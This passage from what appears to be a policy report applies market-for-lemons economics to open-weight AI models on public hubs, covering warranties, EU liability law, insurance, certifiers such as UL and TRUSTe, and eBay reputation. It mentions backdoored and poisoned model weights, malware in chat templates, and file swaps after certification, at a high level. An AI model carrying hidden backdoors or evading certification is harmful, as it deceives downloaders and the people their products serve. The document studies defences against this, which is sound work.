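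No one knows how common it is for hosted models to have backdoors in their weights, to have flaws that appear only after compression, or to be unlabelled copies of models without refusals. None of the attacks described above depended on altered weights. Attackers may not need to alter weights while a fake model with no weights can get 28,412 downloads. But none of these scans could have found a backdoor in the weights, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that there are none.

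A random sample would give at least a partial answer. If researchers ran a backdoor scanner on 3,000 randomly chosen models and found nothing, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than one model in 1,000 had a backdoor of a kind the scanner reliably detects.

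## Warranties and liability, and how far they reach free models

According to Offer, warranties limit the damage that lemons do to the used-car market. Free models almost never come with a warranty. Whether a warranty could help their users depends on why a promise to pay for repairs is evidence of quality, and on how reliable that evidence is for ordinary products.

### Why a warranty costs a bad maker more

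Suppose two firms make washing machines that look the same, but 2% of one firm's machines break down and 20% of the other's do. If each repair costs 1,000, a promise of free repairs costs the good firm an average of 20 per machine and the bad firm 200. If buyers will pay 100 extra for a machine with a warranty, the good firm gains 80 per machine by offering one and the bad firm loses 100. At any premium between 20 and 200, only the good firm profits from offering a warranty, so buyers can treat a warranty as evidence of quality.

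Good machines usually cost more to make, but Wehrt's survey of the economics, *Warranties* (1998), shows when the firm that makes them can still undercut a bad one. Suppose the good firm's machines cost 600 to make and the bad firm's cost 500. Without warranties, buyers can't tell the machines apart, so they choose the cheaper one and spend an average of 200 on repairs, or 700 in all. With full warranties, each firm's price has to cover repairs, so the good firm can sell at 620, while the bad firm needs 700.

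If the good machine cost 800 to make, the bad firm could offer the same warranty and still charge less. Kirmani and Rao (2000) explain in *No Pain, No Gain*, a review of research on quality signals, that the warranty then no longer separates good products from bad. Washing machine owners might not mind, since someone else pays for the repairs. But for a patient whose records a model had leaked, compensation would be a poorer substitute for safety.

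These calculations assume that the firm pays for every breakdown. If it paid for only one in a hundred, the warranty would cost the good firm 0.20 per machine and the bad firm 2. Both would then offer it even for a premium of 5.

### Do better products carry better warranties?

In 1981 the legal scholar George Priest examined 62 product warranties from 1974 and found no apparent link between a warranty's length and the product's expected life. He argued that warranties place each loss on whoever can prevent it or insure against it most cheaply. Whitford (1982), in *Comment on A Theory of the Consumer Product Warranty*, objected that this was largely armchair theorising. For example, two-thirds of the warranties made customers pay to transport a broken product for repair. Priest thought this might be cheaper for people who lived near a service centre, but Whitford pointed out that it could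 also be a way to discourage claims.

A product's expected life is a loose test of signalling, because a fridge may outlast a toaster and still be less reliable than other fridges. Wiener (1985), in *Are Warranties Accurate Signals of Product Reliability?*, instead used reliability ratings from *Consumer Reports* and found a relationship with warranties for several kinds of goods. A 1988 study by Kelley also found a relationship, but two earlier studies by Bryant and Gerner did not.

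Later work on cars is just as divided. Lázár (2014), in *Quantifying the Economic Value of Warranties*, reviews two studies of the American market. Chu and Chintagunta found that warranties insured buyers and let sellers charge different customers different prices, but found no evidence that they signalled quality. Choi and Ishii studied how buyers chose, and concluded that a warranty attracted them more as a sign of quality than as insurance. Both could be right, because buyers may take a long warranty as a sign of quality even when it isn't one, much as downloaders might trust a badge that most unsafe models also have.

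A less reliable car might have the longer warranty. Balachander (2001) showed in a theoretical model that this can happen when a newcomer competes with an established product whose reliability buyers already know. In *Warranty Length, Product Reliability, and Secondary Markets*, Fu, Atasu and Tereyağoğlu (2022) found signs in US car data that the most and least reliable makers offer longer warranties than those in between. They suggest that makers of unreliable cars can limit the cost of long warranties by buying back used cars.

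A warranty's effect also depends on who offers it. Kirmani and Rao cite an experiment in which warranties worked as signals only for firms with a good reputation. But Che, Katayama and colleagues found, in *Warranty, Seller Reputation, and Buyer Experience*, that a warranty raised prices in eBay car auctions most for sellers with less established reputations. Lesser-known sellers presumably need a warranty more, and benefit from one if buyers expect them to honour it. Pseudonymous model publishers lack the reputation that made warranties believable in the experiment, and downloaders have little reason to expect them to pay.

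A warranty can be worth having even if it doesn't signal quality. *A reexamination of the "lemons" market* (1986) models a market where buyers find warranty terms too much trouble to interpret before buying. Firms still offer warranties, and the outcome is never worse overall than when warranties act as signals, and is often better. A company that built a product on a free model might likewise value a promise of compensation even if the promise revealed nothing about the model's safety.

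### What American law changed

The Magnuson-Moss Warranty Act of 1975 doesn't require anyone to give a warranty, but it does require written warranties to have clear terms. A manufacturer that gives one can't disclaim the basic warranties that state law implies in a sale, and a customer who wins in court can recover legal fees. The Act covers tangible consumer goods, so it offers little protection to someone who downloads a model.

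State lemon laws, starting with Connecticut's in 1982, went further for new cars. Typically, the manufacturer has to replace the car or buy it back if the same serious fault returns after several repair attempts, or if the car spends 30 days out of service. These laws settle whether a car is bad by counting repair attempts and days out of service. A similar rule wouldn't help the victims of a backdoor that never visibly misbehaves, because they would have no failures to count.

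Some states also mark the ownership papers of a car that its manufacturer has bought back, to warn the next buyer. The mark often disappears when someone exports the car, much as an "uncensored" tag disappears when someone compresses a model and uploads the copy without it. Rules that rely on disclosure alone have a weaker record. A Wisconsin law that made dealers disclose defects apparently didn't improve the quality of the cars they sold or affect prices, although prices did reflect warranty cover.

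### What a free model lacks

A warranty costs a bad maker more than a good one only if the defect appears, the buyer can trace the sale, a court will enforce the promise, and the seller can pay. If each condition holds 90% of the time, the maker pays for about two-thirds of failures, and the good firm's advantage in the washing-machine example falls from 180 to about 118. If even one condition holds only 1% of the time, the advantage falls below 2.

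*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains why a warranty must cover something that can be observed after the sale. A jeweller can guarantee a diamond's weight because anyone can put it on a scale. A carmaker can't easily prove that it builds cars well, but it can guarantee against breakdowns. By this standard, a model publisher could guarantee that a file contains no malware, or that the model refuses 95% of a published list of harmful requests, because users could check both. A guarantee against backdoors would cost a dishonest publisher little, since few users would discover one. Kirmani and Rao make the same point about a 1,000-hour warranty on light bulbs, which few buyers could claim on because hardly anyone counts the hours.

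Tracing a model is harder than tracing a car. The hub knows which account uploaded a file, but it may be impossible to identify the account's owner. The user may also have a compressed copy of a merge of two fine-tuned models, each from a different publisher, and the flaw could have come from either model, the merge or the compression.

Courts can do little about a publisher they can't identify, or one in a country where the user can't afford to sue. Kirmani and Rao give the example of a domestic brand sold in an airport duty-free shop. The brand's warranty is worthless to a traveller who never returns. Even a publisher who gives a real name may not have the money to pay damages.

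A free model also brings in no money to cover claims. If a careful hobbyist's model failed for 2% of 10,000 users and each failure cost 1,000, full compensation would be 200,000. No sensible hobbyist would promise to pay that, even for a model that was safe by ordinary standards, so users can infer almost nothing about a publisher's care from the lack of a warranty.

Two features of models would make warranties difficult even for a rich, reputable publisher. Wehrt notes that manufacturers often exclude products that customers have opened or misused. People download open-weight models to change them, and a user's own fine-tuning can weaken refusals. Wehrt also distinguishes faults in individual items from design flaws that affect every copy, and expects no warranty from a maker who knows of a design flaw. Copies of a model file are identical, so they all share any flaw in the original, and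 a publisher could face no claims for years and then thousands at once.

### Licences that promise nothing

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these, 223 used the Apache 2.0 licence and 63 the MIT licence. Under both licences, the publisher supplies the work "as is", without warranty, and disclaims liability for damage, though Apache makes an exception where the law requires otherwise. Some publishers add acceptable use policies, which restrict the downloader but provide no guarantees about the model.

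Careful and careless publishers use the same disclaimers, so a disclaimer is almost no help in telling them apart. Publishers have good reason to use one, since they are giving away models that strangers may use in a hospital or a toy.

The Apache licence also allows anyone who redistributes the work to sell a warranty on it, at their own risk. A company could therefore test a free model and sell customers a guarantee. Customers would then have a contract with a named seller that probably has some money, which is most of what a free model lacks. But the seller would struggle to price a guarantee against flaws it couldn't test for.

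### The EU's new product liability rules

A company can't always escape liability by disclaiming it. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the new Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for certain harms from defective products even if they weren't careless. It applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Member states must write it into national law by the same date (EU Monitor, *Directive 2024/2853*, 2024). Older products stay under rules from 1985, which left unclear whether software was a product.

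The new rules cover software, including AI systems, whether people run it on their own machines or through a website. They don't cover mere information or source code. A file of weights does nothing until a program runs it, so a court might have to decide whether weights supplied alone count as software.

Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers develop or supply it outside a commercial activity. The directive's recitals (its introductory explanations) add that uploading such software to an open repository doesn't count as putting it on the market unless the upload is part of a commercial activity. Software given away at no charge can still be commercial, for example if people provide personal data in exchange for it and the supplier uses that data for anything other than improving the software's security or compatibility.

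A student who uploads a fine-tuned model for fun is therefore probably safe from claims under the directive. The directive's effect is less clear when a large company releases a free model to attract customers to its paid services. The recitals also describe open-source software as having openly shared source code and a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. An open-weight model with secret training code and a list of forbidden uses may not qualify, even if its publisher earns nothing from it.

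When a company builds an exempt model into a product and sells it, the company is liable for the model's defects and the model's publisher isn't. The rules divide responsibility roughly as follows, assuming that the model counts as software and the injury is of a kind the directive covers:

| Situation | Who is liable under the directive |
|---|---|
| A hobbyist uploads a free open-source model with no commercial purpose | Not the hobbyist |
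| A company sells a health app built on that model | The company |
| A company sells a defective model to the app's maker, who builds it in | Both companies, and the injured person can claim the full amount from either |
| A company substantially changes a free model and sells the result | The company, unless it proves that the defect lies in a part it didn't affect |
| A company gives away a model to promote a paid service | Possibly the company, if a court treats the release as commercial |

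The defence for companies that modify a model suits machines with separate parts. If someone replaces a car's brakes, a court can tell whether the fault lay in the brakes or the steering. Fine-tuning can shift weights throughout a model, so it may be hard to show that a flaw lies in a part that fine-tuning didn't affect.

Where the directive applies, a contract or licence can't take away an injured person's rights. Claimants normally have to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, but courts can order a company to hand over documents. If a defect or causal link is excessively difficult to prove for technical reasons, a court must presume it once the claimant shows that it is likely, though the company can try to disprove it.

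The rules leave out much of the harm that has come from hubs. Individuals can claim for injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, for damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, and for the loss of data they don't use for work. Purely financial losses and breaches of privacy don't qualify on their own, although other laws may cover them. The directive would therefore not compensate a company whose server had mined cryptocurrency for an attacker, or a person whose only loss was a stolen password.

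A company escapes liability for a hidden backdoor if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. The test depends on what was known in general, so a firm can't use this defence just because it never looked. Each better scanner that researchers publish makes the defence harder to use, which gives companies a reason to keep up with the research. Most claims also expire after ten years, and a backdoor could stay dormant for longer than that.

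Hubs themselves face little risk of liability. The directive can make an online shop liable if consumers reasonably think they are buying from the shop itself and the shop can't name the real supplier within a month. A hub that lists free models under their publishers' account names probably doesn't meet those conditions.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

A separate EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, sets security requirements for software and connected devices instead of compensating victims. Most of its duties start in December 2027. In *CRA & PLD* (2024), written when the European Parliament voted on both laws, the advocacy group Free Software Foundation Europe welcomed a broad exemption that protects individual developers and non-profit work.

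The Cyber Resilience Act exempts open-source software that its makers don't supply commercially, and hosting a file on an open repository doesn't in itself count as selling it. Foundations and other organisations that give sustained support to open-source software meant for commercial use have lighter duties. They must have a security policy and cooperate with regulators, but they don't face the Act's fines.

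Manufacturers have to take reasonable care over the components they use, including free ones. If they find a vulnerability in one, they must tell whoever maintains it. For example, a company that found malware in the chat template of a model it had built into a product would have to report it to the model's maintainer. The Act also allows for voluntary schemes to certify the security of open-source software, which could let companies pay for checks that hobbyists can't afford.

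### What insurers will cover

A company liable for an AI product can try to insure itself. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering cover through Lloyd's of London for legal claims over AI tools that perform worse than expected. But Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that let them exclude generative AI from general liability policies starting in January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drew up a much broader AI exclusion for several kinds of business policy.

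Shared flaws help explain insurers' caution. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 2% chance of a $1 million claim in a given year. If the claims are independent, it pays about $20 million in a typical year. If the claims would all come from a single flaw in a model that every company uses, the average is still $20 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 49 years out of 50 and $1 billion in the other.

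To cover poor performance, an insurer also needs a measure of what performance to expect, so it has a reason to demand tests before it sells a policy. A lower premium for a well-tested model would reward care directly. Few tests reliably detect backdoors, so an insurer has little to base a premium on when covering them.

### Making deployers pay

The case for holding commercial deployers liable is that they know how they will use a model, can test it for that use, and earn money that can pay for tests and claims. In the earlier example, 1,000 downloaders each stood to gain $20 from a $2,000 safety test, so none of them ran it. A company with 1,000 customers, liable for all the harm they suffered, would save $20,000 in claims by running the same test. It would also have a reason to prefer publishers who could show their own test results. In the laboratory repair market, liability was the safeguard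 that worked, although the rules guaranteed that sellers met their obligations.

A deployer might respond by picking a model with a famous name, which costs less than testing. If it does test, it might keep the results private, so the model's other users learn nothing from them. A start-up with no insurance may go bankrupt before paying anyone.

The main fear is that liability would discourage people from sharing models at all, which is the EU's stated reason for exempting non-commercial open source. Suppose sharing a model is worth $100 to a careful hobbyist, in satisfaction and reputation, and there is a one in 10,000 chance that it leads to a $2 million claim. The expected cost is $200, so the hobbyist stops sharing, even if thousands of people would have benefited. An attacker with a throwaway account loses nothing, because no court will find them. Liability for every publisher would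 therefore cause the adverse selection it was supposed to prevent, by driving away careful people who can be identified and have savings to lose while leaving the worst uploaders in place.

That objection is much weaker against liability for companies that sell products built on free models, because they can raise prices, buy insurance where it exists, or choose a different model. Companies that give models away for commercial reasons are harder cases. Many can afford to test what they release, but some might respond to the risk of liability by keeping their weights private.

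Deployer liability doesn't protect people who take a model directly from a hub. If the school had bought its homework helper from a software company, a pupil injured by the helper might have a claim against that company. But the pupil would have no claim against a hobbyist under the directive if a teacher had downloaded the same model from the hobbyist's page.

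## Certification bodies in other markets

The school in that example needs help before it installs the model, when it has no loss to claim for. An outside certifier could help by testing models and marking those that pass. The mark's value as a signal would depend on its discriminating power, h − l. A certifier can usually get h close to 1 by passing most good products. Keeping l low is harder, because the certifier must refuse to pass bad products from paying customers.

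### Underwriters Laboratories and the insurers

At the 1893 world's fair in Chicago, fires kept breaking out in buildings full of new electric wiring. Worried insurers turned to an electrical inspector, William Merrill. According to *Our History* by Underwriters Laboratories (UL), Merrill opened a testing laboratory in 1894 with two employees, $350 of equipment and modest support from two regional insurers' organisations. That laboratory became UL, whose mark is now on billions of products.

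The insurers had a direct interest in accurate tests. As the Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation* explains, once a customer has paid the premium, any covered loss falls on the insurer, so the insurer gains from each loss it prevents. If a badly made lamp went into 20,000 insured homes and burned down 20 of them, at $5,000 a house, the insurers would lose $100,000, far more than a laboratory could earn by approving the lamp.

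Manufacturers paid for UL's tests even though fire insurers sponsored it. In a 1912 speech, reprinted in Schulte's *Fire Protection History-Part 49* (2011), the president of the National Board of Fire Underwriters described the arrangement. The board, a national body of fire insurers, had paid for UL's buildings and took no rent or dividends, while manufacturers covered the running costs of testing their own products. UL therefore took money from the companies it judged, but the insurers would bear the losses from its mistakes. The insurers' direct funding ended in 1916, when manufacturers' fees could cover UL's costs, according to Wernick's company history *Underwriters Laboratories, Inc*. Morgan (1955), in *Behind the U.L. Label*, still described the board as UL's sponsor.

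UL also kept checking products after it had approved them. In a 1914 speech, reprinted in *Fire Protection History-Part 91* (Schulte, 2012), Merrill called it a "fallacy" to judge a factory's whole output by tests on one sample. UL's inspectors visited about 1,000 factories, daily if necessary, and labelled only goods that matched the sample UL had tested. In some industries they also collected and retested goods that people had been using for months or years. By then 60% of UL's work took place outside its laboratories.

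UL was willing to withhold its mark for years. Wernick describes an electric iron that came out in 1912 and sold well, although early models often started fires. UL didn't list a flat iron until 1926, when it approved one with automatic temperature control. Plenty of people bought irons that UL hadn't listed, which shows the limit of a voluntary mark.

It's hard to say how many fires UL prevented, because much of this history comes from UL and its sponsors and doesn't compare fires caused by labelled and unlabelled goods. At least one manufacturer, a maker of fire hoses, objected to the system and sued the insurers' board, alleging that the board was a monopoly in restraint of trade.

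Testing is also slow and expensive. According to another entry on UL in the same encyclopedia, it usually costs several thousand dollars a product and takes about six months. At $5,000 each, testing the 200 most popular models on Hugging Face would cost $1 million, and testing all 3 million, $15 billion.

Insurers later applied the same idea to cars, founding and funding a research institute to make vehicles safer and reduce losses from crashes (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). But an insurer that excludes AI from its policies has no AI claims to reduce, so it has little reason to pay for a laboratory that tests models.

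### Paying pollution auditors to tell the truth

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that could pollute heavily must send the regulator a yearly audit by an outside firm. For a long time, they chose and paid the auditor. The rules looked strict because auditors had to renew their certification every two years, couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports.

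*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit. Proper measurements would have cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were probably inventing their readings.

With the regulator's help, the researchers tried a different system for two years in about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. Each of those plants got a randomly assigned auditor, who was paid a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

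The researchers also sent engineers to plants under the old system to take their own readings. Auditors reported particles in chimney smoke above the legal limit at 7% of plants, while the engineers found them above it at 59%. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%.

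These figures allow a rough estimate of discriminating power. The engineers found that 44% of readings were over the limit at plants under the old system. If auditors never failed a clean reading, they must have passed about 65% of the dirty ones, which gives a discriminating power of 0.35. If plants under the new system were equally dirty, auditors passed about 12% of dirty readings there, and discriminating power rose to 0.88.

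Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so better auditors were not the reason.

The rechecks probably mattered because they made the penalties believable. An auditor who gains b from a false report and loses L if caught will be tempted to file one whenever b is greater than qL, where q is the chance of getting caught. If q is 20%, a penalty of more than five times the gain is enough to deter cheating. If nobody checks, q is zero and no penalty has any effect, however large.

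Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they couldn't measure the effect of each one separately. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. They doubt that higher pay would have worked without checks, since auditors could have just pocketed it.

Pollution itself fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, nearly all of it at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This seems to be because the regulator mostly reserved severe penalties for extreme violations. When its own inspectors found pollution between 1 and 1.5 times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases. Above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70%. Accurate audits therefore improved behaviour where a bad result could have serious consequences. If a hub only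 published audit results, those consequences could come only from downloaders.

The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought $7,300 in benefits. They caution that it might work less well over a longer period, for example if the engineers doing the rechecks began colluding with the auditors.

### The TRUSTe seal

TRUSTe charged websites up to $7,999 a year to certify how they handled customers' privacy. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared sites that had its seal with sites that didn't. The data came from SiteAdvisor, a company that Edelman advised. Its software filled in each site's sign-up forms, using a new email address for each form, and counted the junk mail that followed. It also used isolated virtual computers to install any programs the sites offered and check for spyware.

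Edelman ran the comparison on about half a million popular sites, and repeated it for the privacy seal of BBBOnLine, a rival with stricter entry rules:

| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without the TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With the BBBOnLine seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without the BBBOnLine seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

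About 0.17% of trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones, so a well-informed visitor should have trusted a site less for displaying it. The result held when Edelman accounted for sites' popularity and when he compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads.

TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' descriptions of their own practices. It had reportedly withdrawn only two certificates in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and decided that none required a member to change anything. A bad site could therefore get the seal about as easily as a good one, and in Spence's model a signal can't separate good sites from bad ones if it is equally easy for both to get.

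That would make the seal useless, but it doesn't explain why bad sites were more likely to have it. They probably had more to gain. Elfenbein, Fisman and McManus (2015), in *Market Structure, Reputation, and the Value of Quality Certification*, found that eBay's badge for top sellers helped most when a seller had a short track record. Suppose a seal costs $5,000 a year. A famous, honest shop might gain only $2,000 from it, because customers already trust it. An unknown site that sells its visitors' addresses to spammers might gain $20,000. If both can pass, only the unknown site will apply.

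TRUSTe (2006) disputed the study, stating that 12% of applicants failed and that every certified site had to make changes before certification. But a failure rate doesn't show whether the right applicants failed. Edelman (2006) accepted that two of the four bad sites the study had named no longer held the seal.

A better defence is that SiteAdvisor wasn't testing what TRUSTe had promised. TRUSTe's rules were about privacy policies, and a site could send its users hundreds of emails a week without breaking them. TRUSTe was therefore less dishonest than it looks from the numbers, but visitors who took the seal to mean that a site was safe were still misled. A badge for safe file formats could similarly mislead downloaders into thinking that the model itself is safe.

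TRUSTe's seal also seems to have become less reliable over time. Edelman looked up old membership lists and assumed that sites had always behaved as they did in 2006. On that assumption, none of its 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 members in January 2006. The 3.4% is lower than the 5.4% in the table because it is a share of the whole membership. Reputable early members had given the seal a good name, and worse sites could then benefit from that name by buying the seal.

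BBBOnLine examined applicants in more detail and, according to Wernick, hired UL in 1999 to monitor whether members followed its rules. Its results look much better, but they are based on only three bad sites and could be due to chance. Edelman found no evidence that, among sites with forms or downloads, those with the BBBOnLine seal were safer. The stricter process was also slow, and BBBOnLine had issued only 631 privacy certificates before it stopped taking applications.

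### Breast implants that nobody tested

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants with a European safety certificate while filling many of them with cheap industrial silicone. PIP paid TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, to audit its quality system. The auditors did not test the implants, and they told PIP when they were coming, so its staff could hide the industrial silicone. By the time French health inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, hundreds of thousands of women had PIP implants.

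The audits might have caught a careless manufacturer with poor records, but they were little use against one that kept good records describing a different product from the one it sold. In 2017 the European Union's highest court ruled that certifiers like TÜV Rheinland had no general duty to make surprise visits or test products, though they had to act if they saw evidence of a problem. Newer EU rules require at least one surprise audit every five years.

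The same gap could arise with AI models if a certifier reviewed a publisher's testing procedures but not the file on the hub. The gap would be easy to close, because a certifier can download the same file as everyone else without telling the publisher.

### Shopping for a credit rating

Companies and governments borrow by selling bonds, and rating agencies grade how likely they are to repay. As Dranove and Jin explain, US regulators required a rating from an approved agency for all public bonds, but let the bond's seller choose and pay the agency. Before the 2008 financial crisis, agencies gave their top grade, triple-A, to huge numbers of investments built from risky mortgages. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission later found that Moody's had downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it rated triple-A in 2006.

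A seller that can choose its certifier can get a misleading result even if every certifier is honest. Suppose each rating agency passes 90% of good bonds and mistakenly passes 20% of bad ones. The discriminating power of a single agency's rating, meaning the difference between those two pass rates, is 0.7. If sellers can try three agencies and publish only the best result, and the agencies' mistakes are independent, 99.9% of good bonds and 48.8% of bad ones pass, so discriminating power falls to 0.51. With ten agencies, 89% of bad bonds pass and discriminating power falls to 0.11.

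Adding competitors can therefore make ratings worse. Dranove and Jin cite research showing that as the agency Fitch took a larger share of the market for company bonds, ratings became more favourable to sellers and less informative. But a newcomer can also do well with a stricter test, if buyers know that it is stricter. When Standard & Poor's began rating insurance companies, it was stricter than the established agency, and the stronger insurers tended to ask for its rating.

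There is also some evidence that payment biases ratings. Duflo and colleagues mention a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more when the one paid by companies had more business to lose. Defenders of the agencies reply that ratings change slowly so that they don't rise and fall with the economy.

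Telling buyers about the conflict of interest may not help. Dranove and Jin describe research in which people failed to discount biased advice enough, and advisers who had admitted their bias felt freer to exaggerate.

### Improving only what the certifier measures

Government inspectors can avoid these conflicts, and some of their schemes have worked well. In 1998 Los Angeles County made restaurants display their hygiene grades, and hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by 20%. In the study that Dranove and Jin cite, the improvement came largely from better hygiene in restaurants and homes, so the grades worked without many customers having to switch restaurants.

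But sellers may neglect whatever the published measures leave out. When the US government began publishing some measures of nursing home quality, those measures improved slightly while unpublished ones got worse. Hospitals in New York and Pennsylvania responded to published death rates for heart surgery by avoiding very sick patients. If a safety certificate for models covered only refusals, publishers might cut back on checks for poisoned data, or pass the test by making models refuse so often that they become tiresome to use.

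### What to ask about a certifier

The certifiers in these cases differed in who paid, who chose them, and how much anyone could find out afterwards:

| Certifier | Who paid | Who chose the certifier | Later checks | What others could see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL in its early years | Manufacturers, with buildings from insurers | Manufacturers | Frequent factory inspections | Labels on approved goods |
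| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | Very few | Reports to the regulator |
| Gujarat, new system | A central fund | Researchers, at random | Surprise repeats of 20% of readings | Reports to the regulator |
| TRUSTe | The website | The website | Mostly in response to complaints | A list of members |
| TÜV Rheinland, for PIP | The manufacturer | The manufacturer | Announced visits | The certificate |
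| Credit ratings | The bond's seller | The bond's seller | Reviews by the agency | Ratings the seller had bought |

Sellers paying their certifier is a warning sign, but the arrangement worked for UL because its backers lost money when it made mistakes. For models, a fund paid for by the companies that use them could play a similar role to UL's backers. A hub could then assign certifiers at random, as in Gujarat, so that publishers couldn't look for a lenient one. If NVIDIA owned the hub, someone else would need to assign certifiers to NVIDIA's own models.

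A second tester can easily recheck results for malware or refusals, but rechecking for backdoors is much harder because the second tester may miss the same ones. Dranove and Jin describe a way around this from car emissions testing. Garages that pass dirty cars attract more customers, so many local authorities test the garages anonymously. A hub could plant backdoors in 50 models and submit them to a certifier under ordinary account names. If the certifier passed 20 of them, l would be about 0.4 for backdoors of that kind. Attackers might use other kinds, so the hub would have to keep inventing new ones.

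Publishing failures would make it harder for publishers to shop around for a certifier that will pass their model. If certifiers published every attempt, a downloader could tell a model that passed its only test from one that passed on the tenth try. But some publishers wouldn't apply. When US health insurers could choose whether to report their quality through a national certifier, only about half did, and some of those that supplied data told the certifier not to publish their results. A hub could make publishers less afraid to apply by giving them time to fix a flaw before it announced the failure.

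A certificate also needs to be tied to the product that was tested. If it belongs to a model's page, an attacker can get a clean model certified and then replace the file. Once attackers learn to do this, l can rise as high as h, however good the test was. The Mir2k account made this kind of switch within days.

Models are easier to certify than fire hoses in one respect: every exact copy of a model file is the same, whereas UL had to keep sending inspectors because the next hose off the line might be worse. A certifier can calculate a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and issue the certificate for that code alone. Anyone can then check in seconds whether they have the version that passed. The certificate would still need an expiry date, because researchers may discover new attacks on a file that hasn't changed.

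A certificate would also lapse whenever someone compressed or fine-tuned the model, so each new version would need its own test. If a certifier took six months to test one derivative of a Qwen model, people would upload more than 30,000 others in that time.

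## Reputation systems and standards labels

A reputation system could keep up with that pace, because users check models as they use them. The most studied is that of the auction site eBay, where buyers and sellers rate each other after a sale. When researchers began testing it, a rating was +1, 0 or −1, and each listing showed the seller's positive ratings minus the negative ones.

### What a good name earns on eBay

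Sellers with high scores may get better prices for reasons unrelated to the score, such as better goods or clearer descriptions. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, dealt with this by having one person sell under several names. A postcard dealer with a score above 2,000 put together 200 pairs of similar lots. The dealer sold one lot from each pair, chosen at random, under the usual name and the other under one of seven new accounts. The dealer wrote all the descriptions and packed all the parcels.

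The dealer's established account sold 63% of its lots, and the new accounts sold 56%. After discarding two pairs because of a pricing mistake, the researchers estimated that buyers would pay 8.1% more to the established account, or about $1.23 on a typical lot. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from slightly below zero to about 19%. Some of the premium may have come from customers who already knew the dealer.

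Bad ratings had no measurable effect. The researchers bought from three of the new accounts and complained once or twice about each that the goods were not as described. The dealer then listed 35 more pairs. Accounts with complaints sold 14 lots and those without sold 16, at similar prices.

This second test was small, but buyers had good reason to care about complaints. In other eBay data, sellers with short, spotless records got a neutral or negative rating on 0.7% of later sales, compared with 2.5% for sellers who already had such a rating. Resnick and colleagues suspect that most buyers looked only at the total score, which one complaint barely changes. In 2003 eBay also started showing the percentage of positive ratings, and another study found that bad ratings affected prices only after that change. If a hub leaves safety complaints on a separate discussion page, most downloaders will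 probably never see them.

### Ratings cover only what buyers notice

Baseball cards are a closer match to AI models, because buyers have trouble judging a card's condition even after it arrives. Collectors grade cards from 1 to 10, and tiny flaws in the corners or surface can greatly change the price. In the early 2000s, a professional grader charged $6 to $20 to assess a card and seal it in a plastic case with its grade. Sellers of ungraded cards could claim any condition.

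In *Price, Quality and Reputation*, Jin and Kato (2005) first tracked 1,124 eBay auctions. Buyers paid 33% more for ungraded cards that sellers claimed were a grade of 9, and 51% more for those claimed to be a perfect 10, than for ungraded cards with lower claimed grades. Jin and Kato then bought about 100 ungraded cards, half of them from the sellers with the boldest claims, and sent them to a grader.

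| | Boldest claims | Modest or no claims |
|---|---|---|
| Cards that were fake or never arrived | 9 | 2 |
| Average grade of the genuine cards | 7.30 | 7.37 |
| Average grade, counting fake and missing cards as zero | 6.06 | 7.05 |

The boldest claims were therefore a sign of fraud, and buyers were paying extra for them. Buyers were still somewhat skeptical, since an ungraded Ken Griffey Jr. card with a claimed 10 sold for about $94 while one with a professional 10 sold for $1,450. But the winners of auctions with a claimed 10 tended to have less experience on eBay than other buyers. A publisher can make an unsupported safety claim on a model card as easily as a seller can claim a 10.

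Sellers' ratings were more useful, because highly rated sellers were less likely to send a fake card or nothing at all. But among the genuine cards that arrived, the seller's rating was unrelated to the card's condition. Jin and Kato point out that eBay's feedback mostly covers whether a sale went through properly, and rarely the quality of the item.

Feedback on models probably works in much the same way. Users soon find out whether a model loads, writes decent code or refuses too many ordinary requests, so models from a publisher with a good reputation probably do well on those points. But users won't notice a backdoor that is never triggered while they are using the model. The eBay buyers could have sent their cards to a grader for a few dollars, whereas downloaders have no equally reliable test for backdoors.

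### Why a bad record may not matter

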